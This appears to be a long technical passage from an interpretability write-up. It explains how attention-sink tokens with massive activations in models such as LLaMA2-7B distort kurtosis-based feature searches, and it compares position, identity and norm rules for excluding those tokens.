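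Constancy is the property that matters for a kurtosis search, and massive activations have it even in GPT-2, which depends little on them. However, Owen and colleagues computed separate averages for first tokens and later positions because the sizes differ so much. In LLaMA2-7B, the delimiter's values are less than a third of the first token's. The sink tokens point in the same direction but differ in length, so a single number for their projection $a$ is an approximation in any model with more than one kind of sink token.

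### Whether massive activations cause attention sinks

The 2024 paper argued that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on the tokens that carry them. In support of this, Shi and colleagues found that attention sinks begin in the layer right after the massive activations appear. They also weakened the sinks by masking the attention-input channels with large normalisation weights.

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) tested whether attention sinks depend on the large channels. In three models, he fixed the three channels with the largest values to either zero or their median, at every token and after every layer. In Llama-3-8B, average attention to the start marker fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while fixing three random channels changed nothing. In GPT-2 it went from 0.547 to 0.550, and in Pythia-410m from 0.640 to 0.713. The sink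 therefore depended on these three channels in Llama-3-8B but not in the other two models. The test used only eight sequences, and because Li fixed no more than three channels, others may have sustained the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia.

Li's intervention also badly damaged the predictions of all three models, whereas zeroing GPT-2's massive activations was harmless in the table above. The results probably differ because Owen and colleagues overwrote only the massive values, in one layer, while Li overwrote whole channels. Some channels of GPT-2 models are large at every token, as Kaul and colleagues observed in GPT2-Medium, so overwriting them removes information from ordinary tokens too.

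The strongest evidence against a necessary link comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if some position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30 per cent of its attention on average.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
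|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The third and fourth models have sinks but no values near the usual size. The last has values ten times larger than normal and few sinks. The group concludes that sinks and massive activations occur together because of common design choices, mainly normalising each block's input but not its output. Owen and colleagues also removed the massive activations from a billion-parameter model by replacing its normalisation layers, and attention remained somewhat concentrated.

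*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* instead proposes that attention sinks limit how much ordinary tokens mix with each other, while massive activations limit mixing between sink tokens and the rest. The paper reports that removing the sink token's value vector can bring sinks back in a model with all massive activations suppressed. That would make sense if massive activations mainly keep the sink token's content out of the other tokens.

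Li found that removing the large values from a trained Llama-3-8B also removes its attention sinks. The training experiments show that a model can develop sinks without those values. These findings are compatible because they partly address different questions. The evidence supports both, though there is little of it for Li's.

Whatever the outcome of the dispute, looking for tokens that receive a lot of attention is not a reliable way to locate massive activations for a kurtosis search. In some models this would flag tokens with ordinary activation values, and in others it would miss tokens with enormous ones.

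### A procedure for finding them

The text used to locate massive activations should match the text used for the search in document length, how documents are cut and how the start marker is treated. Sun and colleagues used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Short test sentences are enough to reveal massive activations at the first token, but they may contain none of the delimiters or words that also produce them in longer text.

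To see where the largest activations rise and fall, one can record the three largest absolute values and the median absolute value of the residual stream after each layer adds its output, then plot all four against depth. Averaging over sequences gives a smooth curve, but it helps to keep the maximum over sequences as well, because a kind of token that occurs in only a few sequences hardly affects the average.

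This step can fail if the number format has too small a range. The 16-bit format float16 cannot represent numbers above about 65,500, and Owen and colleagues had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32 bits because the models' activations exceeded that range. A single value stored as infinity makes the variance and kurtosis meaningless for every direction whose projection includes it.

**The criterion.** Apply the definition from the 2024 paper to each value. The activation $h_{t,c}$ of token $t$ in channel $c$ is massive if

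$$|h_{t,c}| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad |h_{t,c}| \gtrsim 1000 \cdot \operatorname{median}|h| ,$$

with the median taken over all tokens and channels of that hidden state. The thresholds are conventions, and some cases fall close to them. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state mentioned above, the fifth-largest value is 157, about 785 times the median, yet Sun and colleagues count at most four massive activations in this model. The ratio can also mislead when the median changes. One training method that Owen and colleagues tried cut the largest activation of their small model from 1,416 to 235, but the median fell from 0.8 to 0.2, so the value still qualified.

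A value below these thresholds can still distort a kurtosis score. In LLaMA2-13B, the third-largest value is 51, which is below both thresholds but more than 100 times the median, so it could still produce a heavy tail. A sensible approach is to use the thresholds to find the affected channels and then examine all large values in them.

For each value that passes, the record should include the sequence, position, token text, channel and signed value. Sorting the records by channel should give a handful of channels, each with values of one sign and with stable ratios between them. Values spread over many channels or tokens are more likely to be outlier features. Sorting by token shows which kinds of token are affected and how often. The list of positions can later serve as an exclusion list.

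In models with gated feed-forward blocks, the weights provide an independent check that doesn't require running any text through the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the overall size of the quadratic form for each channel. In Llama 3 8B, it was exceptionally large for channels 788, 1384 and 4062, the same three that Li lists based on activations.

Massive activations can be located by plotting the length of each token's vector against its position in the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the lengths calculated from the recorded values are about 3,000 for the first token, 930 for the delimiter, and 20 for an ordinary vector, assuming the ordinary vector's entries are roughly Gaussian with a median magnitude of 0.2. The plot also reveals tokens with several moderately large entries, none of which meets the criterion by itself.

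A long vector need not be a sink token, however. Shi and colleagues use a measure of concentration that does not depend on length:

$$C_t = \sum_{c} \left(\frac{h_{t,c}^2}{\sum_j h_{t,j}^2}\right)^{2}.$$

$C_t$ equals 1 if only one channel is nonzero. It is about 0.0007 for a Gaussian vector with 4,096 entries and about 0.62 for a first token with entries of 2,622 and 1,547. Except that it does not subtract the mean, $C_t$ is the kurtosis over channels divided by the number of channels, so the statistic that Kaul and colleagues use to describe outliers also detects sink tokens well.

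Sink tokens have a fixed direction, so another check is to average the normalised vectors of the tokens already on the list and compute the cosine between this average and every other token's vector. Sink tokens, including weaker ones that the thresholds missed, should have cosines near 1.

Researchers should look for massive activations twice, once with the start marker and once without, because the marker can create, move or enlarge them. GPT-2 uses the same token to mark the beginning and the end of a text, so the token also appears mid-sequence when several documents are joined. The list of positions has to show whether the token carries large values there.

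### How models differ

Sun and colleagues sort the models they examined into three groups by the tokens that carry massive activations. The table adds later measurements. A dash means the sources give no channel numbers.

| Model | Tokens with massive activations | Channels | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | first token only | 138, 378, 447 | Sun and colleagues; channels from Li |
| LLaMA2-13B | first token only | 2100, 4743 | Sun and colleagues |
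| MPT-7B | first token only | – | Sun and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B | first token, first full stop or line break | 1415, 2533 | Sun and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | first token, delimiters, words such as "and" and "of" | 2070, 3398 | Sun and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | first token, delimiters, words with little meaning | 2070 | Sun and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-70B | as Mistral-7B, and some numerals | – | Sun and colleagues |
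| Phi-2, Falcon-40B | as Mistral-7B | – | Sun and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | first token, for 99.8% of the vocabulary | 788, 1384, 4062 | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | first token, for 98.4% of the vocabulary | – | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | first token, for 99.9% of the vocabulary | – | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | none without the start marker | – | Owen and colleagues |
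| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | with or without the marker; also some ordinary words | – | Owen and colleagues |
| OLMo-2 7B | none found | – | Owen and colleagues |

The entries for Llama 3 and Qwen come from the test that put each vocabulary item first, so these models could still have massive activations at later delimiters. The ordinary words in Gemma 3 and Falcon-7B include "polished", "mass" and "cold". An explanation based on delimiters and words with little meaning does not easily account for these, and a researcher who removed only first tokens and punctuation would miss them.

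The start marker has different effects in different models. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, Sun and colleagues found the same pattern of positions and channels with and without it. In Mixtral, some of the massive activations moved to the marker when it was added. The three older Gemma models have massive activations only when the marker is present, but leaving it out to avoid them makes the models predict text very badly. Owen and colleagues found that removing the marker raised WikiText perplexity from 8 to 57 in Gemma 2 2B and from 6 to 123 in Gemma 2 9B. Directions found in a model this impaired may not be the ones it normally uses.

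Massive activations largely keep their positions and sizes when LLaMA2 and Mistral models are further trained for chat, though they disappeared from line breaks in the chat version of Mixtral.

A model's family and size do not reliably predict its sink tokens. The three LLaMA2 models differ mainly in size, yet they fall into three different groups, and the middle-sized one has the simplest pattern. OLMo-2 7B has no massive activations by the usual criterion, but its predecessor, OLMo-7B, does, and setting them to zero raises its perplexity from 7 to more than 15,000. A list of positions from one model therefore cannot be reused for another, even for the next version of the same model.

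## Calculating how much kurtosis a few tokens add

How much sink tokens raise the kurtosis of a direction depends mostly on their share $p$ of the sample and their distance $a$ from the ordinary tokens along that direction, in standard deviations. In the examples below, the kurtosis scores are calculated from measured activation sizes.

### A mixture of sink tokens and ordinary tokens

Assume that the ordinary tokens' projections on a direction are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that every sink token has the same projection $a$. The mean over all tokens is then $pa$. Each sink token deviates from this mean by $(1-p)a$. The ordinary tokens are centred $pa$ away from it, so their deviations have an average fourth power of $3 + 6p^2a^2 + p^4a^4$. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives

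$$\text{variance} = (1-p)(1+pa^2),$$

$$\text{fourth central moment} = (1-p)\left[3 + 6p^2a^2 + p\,\big(1-3p(1-p)\big)\,a^4\right].$$

When $p$ is small, most of the terms hardly matter, and the fourth moment divided by the squared variance is

$$\kappa + 3 \approx \frac{3 + p a^4}{(1 + p a^2)^2}.$$

The 3 in the numerator comes from the ordinary tokens and $pa^4$ from the sink tokens. In the denominator, $pa^2$ is the variance that the sink tokens add.

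As $a$ grows, $a^4$ cancels from the numerator and the denominator, and the exact excess kurtosis tends to

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6 .$$

This is the formula for the kurtosis of a sparse feature that is either on or off. Once the sink tokens' values are far enough from the rest, the kurtosis depends only on how rare those tokens are.

Neither assumption has to hold exactly. The largest activations in LLaMA2-7B vary by about 5.5 per cent around their mean, which would raise the limit by only about 1 per cent. Ordinary tokens may also have heavy tails. If their excess kurtosis is $\kappa_0$, the 3 in the numerator becomes $\kappa_0 + 3$.

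### One sink token in 1,024

Suppose a researcher cuts text into pieces of 1,024 tokens, the maximum length Liu and Han used, and only the first token of each piece is a sink token. Then $p = 1/1024$, and the exact formula gives the following scores.

| Distance $a$ | Sink tokens' share of the variance | Sink tokens' share of the fourth moment | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.6% | 0.03 |
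| 5 | 2.4% | 17% | 0.4 |
| 7.4 | 5% | 49% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 9% | 76% | 7.6 |
| 20 | 28% | 98% | 79 |
| 32 | 50% | 99.7% | 253 |
| 100 | 91% | over 99.9% | 838 |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 1,019 |

The sink tokens contribute as much to the fourth moment as the ordinary tokens do when $pa^4 = 3$, which gives $a = (3/p)^{1/4}$, or about 7.4 standard deviations. They contribute as much to the variance only when $pa^2 = 1$, which gives $a = 1/\sqrt{p}$, or 32 standard deviations.

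Between these two distances, sink tokens can dominate a direction's kurtosis while its variance looks fairly normal. At 10 standard deviations, they increase the variance by only about a tenth but account for three quarters of the fourth moment. Beyond 32, kurtosis rises more slowly because the sink tokens also increase its denominator.

The length of the pieces changes all three figures.

| Tokens per piece | Fourth moment doubles at $a$ = | Variance doubles at $a$ = | Highest possible excess kurtosis |
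|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.7 | 8 | 59 |
| 1,024 | 7.4 | 32 | 1,019 |
| 4,096 | 10.5 | 64 | 4,091 |

Longer pieces contain a smaller fraction of sink tokens but allow much higher scores. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different scores for the same direction because they cut their documents into pieces of different lengths. An unexplained cluster of directions with scores just below $1/(p(1-p)) - 6$ is a warning sign, because sink tokens would produce one.

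### The limit set by the sample size

A sample of $n$ tokens also limits the score. Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, reviews the result, which Dalén proved in 1987: before the subtraction of 3, kurtosis cannot exceed

$$n - 2 + \frac{1}{n-1} .$$

A sample reaches this limit when all but one of its values are equal. The mixture formula gives the same number for $p = 1/n$, because a single outlier is the rarest possible group. The limit is 998 for a sample of 1,000 and almost a million for a sample of a million.

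Cox traces the limit to Karl Pearson, who published it in 1916, and shows that it matters for small samples, although Pearson dismissed it as unimportant in practice. Cox drew 10,000 samples of 50 values from a skewed distribution whose true kurtosis is about 114. Their average kurtosis was only 12, and none could exceed 48. Scores from samples of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, even without sink tokens.

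The limit matters most when an algorithm can choose any direction, because it can pick one that points along a single token's vector. In pure Gaussian noise with 4,096 channels, each token's vector has a length of about 64, so a token lies about 64 standard deviations out along its own direction, while the other tokens stay Gaussian. This direction has an excess kurtosis of about 155 with 100,000 tokens and about 17 with a million. A search through pure noise can therefore find scores that look like those of real features. A larger sample fixes this problem but doesn't help against sink tokens, because their number grows with the sample.

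### Random directions in LLaMA2-7B

The two largest activations that Sun and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. A vector with these two entries and nothing else has a length of

$$\sqrt{2556.8^2 + 1507.0^2} \approx 2{,}968 .$$

A random unit vector in 4,096 channels has entries of magnitude about 1/64, so the sink token's projection on it has a root-mean-square size of $2968/64 \approx 46$.

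We have to assume a spread for the ordinary tokens. Sun and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 across sequences at three positions with ordinary values, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a typical channel. The same guess works for a random direction, because its expected variance is the average of the channel variances, regardless of how the channels are correlated. Even if each of this model's ten outlier features had a standard deviation of 6, the spread along a random direction would rise only from 0.5 to 0.58.

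With a spread of 0.5, $a$ is about 93, and one sink token per 1,024 gives the direction an excess kurtosis of about 810. Without sink tokens, its excess kurtosis would be close to zero.

Random directions differ in how much they overlap with the sink direction. The overlap is approximately Gaussian, so we can calculate the whole distribution of scores.

| Random directions, from lowest to highest score | $a$ | Excess kurtosis |
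|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 12 | 13 |
| Median | 63 | 640 |
| 90th percentile | 153 | 935 |
| 95th percentile | 182 | 960 |

About four in five random directions score above 100, and only one in twenty scores below 1.

This makes random directions useless as a null baseline on raw activations. To beat 95 per cent of them, a candidate would need a score above 960, close to the maximum of 1,019 that sink tokens alone can produce. A good feature that is active on 1 per cent of tokens scores at most 95, so if its direction were orthogonal to the sink direction, it would rank below four fifths of the random directions. Liu and Han report a nearly Gaussian baseline, which does not contradict this because they divided each vector by its length first.

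Sink tokens can also reverse the ranking of directions. Suppose the sink tokens have the same projection on two directions, at 93 standard deviations of the background noise. One direction contains only noise. The other also contains a feature that is active on one token in a hundred, at ten noise standard deviations. Without sink tokens, the feature direction scores 23 and the noise direction 0. With them, the feature direction scores about 670 and the noise direction about 810. The feature direction scores lower because the feature increases the variance of the ordinary tokens, so the sink tokens lie fewer standard deviations from the mean.

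The result depends on the assumed spread, but not enough to make the baseline usable. For a direction with the typical overlap, a spread of 0.3 gives an excess kurtosis of about 940, a spread of 1 gives 470, and a spread of 2 gives 120. The spread would have to be almost 8 for the excess kurtosis to fall below 1.

These figures leave out the delimiter that is also a sink token in LLaMA2-7B. Including one delimiter in each piece lowers the score from 810 to about 700, because its smaller values add more to the squared variance than to the fourth moment. With pieces of 4,096 tokens and only the first token as a sink, the score is about 1,900.

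LLaMA2-13B, which has 5,120 channels, is less affected. Sun and colleagues measured massive activations averaging −1,277.5 and −787.8 in this model, and standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8 at ordinary positions. If we assume a standard deviation of 0.7, a typical random direction has an $a$ of about 30 and scores about 220, while the median random direction scores about 80. These scores are still high enough to hide most features.

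### Removing only some of the sink tokens

For a fixed $a$, a smaller share of sink tokens can raise the score. The approximate formula peaks at $p = 1/a^2$, where the excess kurtosis is about $a^2/4$. For $a = 93$, the worst case is one sink token per 8,600 or so ordinary ones, which gives a score of about 2,150.

An exclusion list that misses some sink tokens can therefore increase the kurtosis. In the LLaMA2-7B example, excluding nine in ten of the first tokens raises the typical random direction's score from 810 to about 2,130. The variance falls from more than nine times its normal level to less than twice that level, so the remaining sink tokens lie more standard deviations from the mean. Even one sink token in a sample of a million gives this direction an excess kurtosis of about 73. The score falls below 1 only if the sample contains no more than about one sink token in 74 million.

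### A word detector can have the same score

The mixture formula depends on $p$ and $a$, but not on what the tokens are. Suppose a direction responds perfectly to one word, which makes up one token in 1,000. If the response is 93 standard deviations, the direction has an excess kurtosis of about 800, almost the same as the random direction with its sink tokens.

Real detectors may have a smaller $a$, but they can still score as high as many contaminated directions. The ICA component for the word "after", for example, has an excess kurtosis of 298. If it responded to one token in 1,000 and the other tokens were Gaussian, the tokens it responded to would lie about 35 standard deviations out. A random direction in LLaMA2-7B on which the sink tokens lay equally far out would score the same as this component. The sink tokens would lie further out than that on about seven in ten random directions.

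To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to check which tokens the extreme values belong to. If $p$ and $a$ are equal, the two sets of projections have the same distribution, so they also have the same skewness and the same value of any other statistic that ignores token identity. A less sensitive measure can reduce the influence of rare tokens, but it also reduces the influence of rare words.

### Splitting a score among its tokens

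Every token contributes a non-negative term to the fourth moment, so its share of the total is easy to calculate:

$$c_i = \frac{(z_i - \bar z)^4}{\sum_j (z_j - \bar z)^4} .$$

The shares add up to 1. Multiplying $c_i$ by $\kappa + 3$ gives the token's contribution to the kurtosis before the subtraction of 3.

This made-up example uses sizes that fit LLaMA2-7B. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the first token has a value of 46, a full stop has a value of 14, and one word that activates a real feature has a value of 5. The other 1,021 tokens are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5. The last three columns give each token's share of the fourth moment.

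| Tokens | Projection | All tokens | Without the first token | Without the first token and the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 46 | 99.1% | – | – |
| Full stop | 14 | 0.8% | 97.9% | – |
| Word with the feature | 5 | 0.01% | 1.6% | 76% |
| Other 1,021 tokens together | about ±0.5 | 0.004% | 0.5% | 24% |
| **Excess kurtosis** | | **684** | **173** | **7.6** |

The full stop initially contributes less than 1 per cent of the fourth moment. Once the first token is removed, the full stop accounts for nearly all of what remains, and the score is still 173. Statisticians call this masking, where a large outlier hides a smaller one. The feature becomes visible only when both sink tokens are removed, so researchers should recalculate the shares after each removal. Subtracting a token's share from the old score does not give the new one, because removing the token also changes the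 mean and variance.

In a real search, the useful figure is the share of the kurtosis that all the listed sink tokens contribute together. A researcher can calculate it for many directions in one pass over the data by keeping separate totals for sink tokens and ordinary tokens. The totals needed for each group are the number of tokens and the sums of the first four powers of their projections. These totals are enough to calculate the kurtosis over all tokens, the kurtosis over ordinary tokens alone, and each group's share.

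If the sink tokens account for 99 per cent of the fourth moment, the kurtosis score gives almost no information about the other tokens. A low share does not prove there is a feature, because a memorised string or a single strange document may account for the rest. Listing the tokens with the largest individual shares, along with their text and position, can reveal these cases.

Fourth powers also need enough numerical precision. In float16, any projection of 16 or more overflows when raised to the fourth power. In float32, the fourth power of 2,556.8 is about $4.3\times 10^{13}$, and neighbouring numbers of that size are about 4 million apart, so adding an ordinary token's fourth power doesn't change the sum. Keeping separate sums for the two groups avoids most of the problem, and using 64-bit numbers is safer.

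### Maximising kurtosis as a way to find outliers

Statisticians have used high kurtosis to look for outliers on purpose. Peña and Prieto (1997), in *Robust covariance matrix estimation and multivariate outlier detection*, search for the unit vector $d$ that maximises $\sum_i (d^\top y_i)^4$, where the $y_i$ are the centred and scaled data points. They show that the solution has to be the leading eigenvector of the matrix

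$$M(d) = \sum_i (d^\top y_i)^2\, y_i y_i^\top .$$

This is a covariance matrix that weights each point by its squared projection on $d$. Their algorithm starts from some direction, calculates the leading eigenvector of $M$, uses it as the next direction, and repeats until the direction stops changing. A point far out along $d$ gets more weight, which pulls the next direction further towards it.

On the centred but unscaled activations in the LLaMA2-7B example, the algorithm would get almost exactly to the sink direction in one step from a typical random starting direction, because the sink tokens' part of $M$ is about 100 million times as large as the ordinary tokens' part.

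Peña and Prieto also add a group of identical outliers to a Gaussian sample and let their distance grow without limit. Kurtosis is then highest in the direction of the outliers and lowest in directions perpendicular to it. Sink tokens come close to this idealised case because their vectors are nearly identical and extremely long.

That result concerns the fourth moment of scaled data, whereas $\kappa$ also divides by the squared variance along each direction. The 1997 paper claims that a search using $\kappa$ would first choose directions at right angles to a concentrated group of outliers and choose the direction towards the group last. The mixture formula contradicts this for rare outliers, because the data are Gaussian along directions at right angles to the group, so those directions score zero, while the direction towards the group scores above zero. Later work, including Peña and Prieto's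 own, agrees with the formula.

Peña and Prieto (2007), in *Combining Random and Specific Directions for Outlier Detection and Robust Estimation*, give two numerical examples showing that a small share of outliers raises kurtosis while a large share lowers it. With 10 per cent outliers, the kurtosis along the outliers' direction is 7.85 before subtracting 3, and with 30 per cent it is 1.78. These values are close to the limits from the mixture formula, 8.11 and 1.76.

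*Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) puts the change at a share of $p = 1/2 - 1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 21 per cent, for two Gaussian groups with the same covariance. The excess kurtosis is proportional to $1 - 6p(1-p)$, which is zero at that share. *The use of a common location measure in the invariant coordinate selection* (2015) also gives 21 per cent. The 2007 paper gives 0.289, which equals $1/\sqrt{12}$ and so is probably the distance from one half rather than the share itself. The discrepancy has no practical effect here, since sink tokens usually make up far less than either share.

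Radojičić and colleagues also specify which direction the search finds. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means of the two groups and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each group, kurtosis for a small group is highest along

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_2 - \mu_1) .$$

This is the linear discriminant, the direction a statistician would use to separate the groups if they knew which group each point belonged to. For sink tokens, the reason is that the score rises with $a$ at a fixed $p$, and $a$ is largest along $\theta$.

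Because $a$ is a ratio, a direction can also score high when ordinary tokens vary little along it, so the direction with the highest kurtosis need not be a channel with massive activations or even the sink direction itself. *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026) similarly concludes that, for a broader family of distributions, the angle between a projection and the shift direction does not by itself determine how heavy the tails are. A researcher who checks only whether a high-scoring direction has large entries in the affected channels could miss one that separates sink tokens well.

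The search finds this direction with little error. Radojičić and colleagues compare its precision in large samples with that of a method that knows the groups. For groups that are very far apart, the relative efficiency is

$$\frac{(1-6\beta)^2}{1-3\beta}, \qquad \beta = p(1-p) .$$

With one sink token in 1,024, this is 99 per cent. In this idealised model, a kurtosis search therefore separates sink tokens from the rest almost as well as a classifier given labels for the sink tokens.

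Finding outliers is a normal use of kurtosis in projection pursuit software. *REPPlab* (Fischer, Berro and colleagues, 2018) describes an R package that maximises kurtosis to find outliers and minimises it to find two groups of similar size. Maximising kurtosis is the default, and a separate function marks the data points that lie many standard deviations from the centre along the directions found.

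*Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) considers data with two equal groups and a single outlier. Excess kurtosis is between about −2 and 0 along the direction that separates the groups, but it has no upper limit along the outlier's direction (in a finite sample, Cox's limit applies). Following Caussinus and Ruiz, the paper recommends non-robust measures of kurtosis for data without outliers, or for searches meant to find outliers. Neither case covers a feature search on raw activations, which contain outliers that the search is not meant to find.

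Sink tokens also form the kind of group that kurtosis is especially good at finding. Rocke and Woodruff (2001) write in *Discussion of 'Multivariate Outlier Detection and Robust Covariance Matrix Estimation'* that general-purpose methods cope well with scattered outliers but often fail when the outliers form one or two clusters. In the simulations they discuss where outliers were packed more tightly than the main data, Peña and Prieto's kurtosis method succeeded in 88 per cent of cases, against 41 and 70 per cent for two general-purpose methods. Those samples had only 100 points and much larger shares of outliers, which makes the task harder. Sink tokens are rarer and further out, so other methods should find them easily too.

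In a ranking of a fixed list of directions, sink tokens affect nearly every score, because nearly every candidate overlaps a little with the sink direction. They may affect fewer directions in a search that maximises kurtosis one direction at a time and requires each new projection to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Peña and Prieto point out that the directions found this way are closely related to the components that ICA finds. If the first direction is $\theta$, all later directions are orthogonal to the difference between the two group means. In the idealised mixture, the sink tokens would then have the same average projection as the ordinary tokens on every later direction, so the search would lose only one component to them. This is less certain for real activations, because the first direction has to match $\theta$ very closely. With sink tokens thousands of standard deviations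 out, even a small error leaves part of their projection in the later directions.

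## Excluding the affected tokens

The most direct protection against sink tokens is to exclude them from the sample before computing any mean, variance or fourth moment, but finding all of them is difficult. If a few remain, the scores can be as distorted as before, but a rule that excludes too many tokens also removes the features the search is meant to find.

### Why a nearly complete exclusion is not enough

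Suppose one token in 1,024 is a sink token and an exclusion rule finds only some of the sink tokens. The mixture formula gives these scores for two directions, one where the sink tokens lie 20 standard deviations out and one where they lie 100 out.

| Sink tokens removed | Sink tokens left per million | Excess kurtosis, $a = 20$ | Excess kurtosis, $a = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 977 | 79 | 838 |
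| 90% | 98 | 14 | 2,497 |
| 99% | 10 | 1.5 | 811 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.15 | 96 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 |

At $a = 100$, removing 90 per cent of the sink tokens triples the score because the variance falls so sharply, as in the earlier LLaMA2-7B example. If a share $f$ of the sink tokens remains, the score drops below its starting value only when approximately

$$f < \frac{1}{(p a^2)^2} ,$$

which is 1.05 per cent here. A researcher therefore has to find about 99 per cent of the sink tokens just to get back to the original score. When $pa^2$ is below 1, as it is at $a = 20$, every removal lowers the score.

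Incomplete exclusion also increases the ratio between the directions' scores. The second direction scores about ten times as high as the first before any tokens are removed, and more than 500 times as high after 99 per cent of the sink tokens are removed. The directions that overlap most with the sink direction then rank highest.

### Dropping tokens by position

The simplest rule drops position 0, the first token of each sequence. This is enough where only first tokens carry massive activations, as in LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break in each sequence also carries them, and this rule leaves it in. With the activation values recorded there (802 and 477) and a standard deviation of 0.5 for ordinary tokens, this delimiter lies about 29 standard deviations from the mean along a typical random direction. One such delimiter per 1,024 tokens gives an excess kurtosis of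 about 210, which is lower than the roughly 700 with both sink tokens included but still far too high for a null baseline.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how well the rule works. They ran up to 128 short WikiText passages through each model and calculated the share of variance in a middle layer that lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction of largest variance. Massive activations can push this share close to 100 per cent. They then repeated the calculation without position 0, and then without position 0 or any special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker.

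| Model | All tokens | Without position 0 | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping position 0 works in GPT-2, and in Llama-3.1-8B if every text begins with the start marker. It has almost no effect in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, where later tokens must also carry very large values. The low shares of variance are encouraging, but they don't prove that every sink token is gone, because sink tokens can dominate a direction's kurtosis while adding little to its variance.

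The Gemma row probably reflects an indexing error that is easy to make. Delisle and Tan define position 0 as the first place in the array. If the software pads shorter texts on the left, that place holds a padding token and the start token comes later. At a sequence length of 512 tokens, where more of the texts would need padding, excluding position 0 changed nothing in Gemma 2 2B. The rule should therefore count from the first non-padding token.

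Researchers also have to count positions in the model's input, not in the original document. If they cut each 3,072-token document into three pieces but drop only the document's first token, two thirds of the sink tokens stay in the sample, and at $a = 100$ the score rises from 838 to about 1,150. In packed data, where several documents share one sequence, a document that starts mid-sequence usually starts with an ordinary token, so dropping that token doesn't remove a sink. When Delisle and Tan packed documents into sequences of 2,049 tokens for Pythia-160M, leaving out the separators between documents lowered PC1's share only from 33.0 to 31.6 per cent.

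A researcher could also drop a longer opening stretch. Sun and colleagues report that in Mixtral the sink tokens of a 4,096-token sequence lie mostly in its early part. Dropping the first 100 positions would remove only 2.4 per cent of the sample, but it could miss some sink tokens, and even a few could distort the kurtosis if $a$ is large.

### Dropping tokens by identity

Special tokens are easy to identify by their token IDs, and excluding them loses little information because they don't represent text. This removes most of the problem in Gemma 2 2B, but has no effect in a model that runs without special tokens.

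Excluding every occurrence of a listed ordinary token is much cruder. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break in a sequence is a sink token. If these two characters make up, say, 5 per cent of the tokens, dropping them all discards about 51 tokens from each 1,024-token sequence to remove one sink token. It also makes it impossible to find real punctuation features, such as the line-break direction that Cunningham and colleagues recovered. A better rule for this model drops only the first full stop or line break in each sequence.

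Other models don't allow such a simple fix. Sun and colleagues found that numerals carry massive activations in LLaMA2-70B only in certain contexts, such as dates and years. In Gemma 3 models and Falcon-7B, some sink tokens are ordinary words that a researcher would be unlikely to think of excluding.

### Dropping tokens by length

A norm rule drops every token whose activation vector is longer than some multiple of the median length. It can be applied without knowing in advance which positions or words are affected, and in many models the affected tokens have much longer vectors than the rest. *The curious case of the bos token*, a post on LessWrong, reports that activations at later positions are typically about a hundred times smaller than those at the start marker in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

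Delisle and Tan tried three cutoffs on Qwen3-8B, using contexts of 128 tokens.

| Layer | Cutoff, in median lengths | Tokens removed | PC1's share before | PC1's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5, 10 or 20 | 0.80% | 99.7% | 2.9% |
| 18 | 5, 10 or 20 | 0.82% | 99.1% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 5 | 0.82% | 75.0% | 7.9% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.82% | 75.0% | 8.0% |
| 30 | 20 | 0.00% | 75.0% | 74.9% |

In the first two layers, the choice of cutoff makes no difference. The share of tokens removed is slightly above 1/128, or 0.78 per cent, so the rule apparently removes the first token of each context and a few others. At layer 30, most sink tokens have vectors between 10 and 20 times as long as the median, so a cutoff of 20 misses nearly all of them. A cutoff that works in the middle of a model can therefore fail near its end.

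A cutoff that is too low removes the strongest examples of real features. To see where this begins, assume that ordinary tokens have the same spread $\sigma$ in each of $d$ channels, so their vectors have a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. A feature that moves a token $a$ standard deviations along one direction then lengthens its vector by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + a^2/d} .$$

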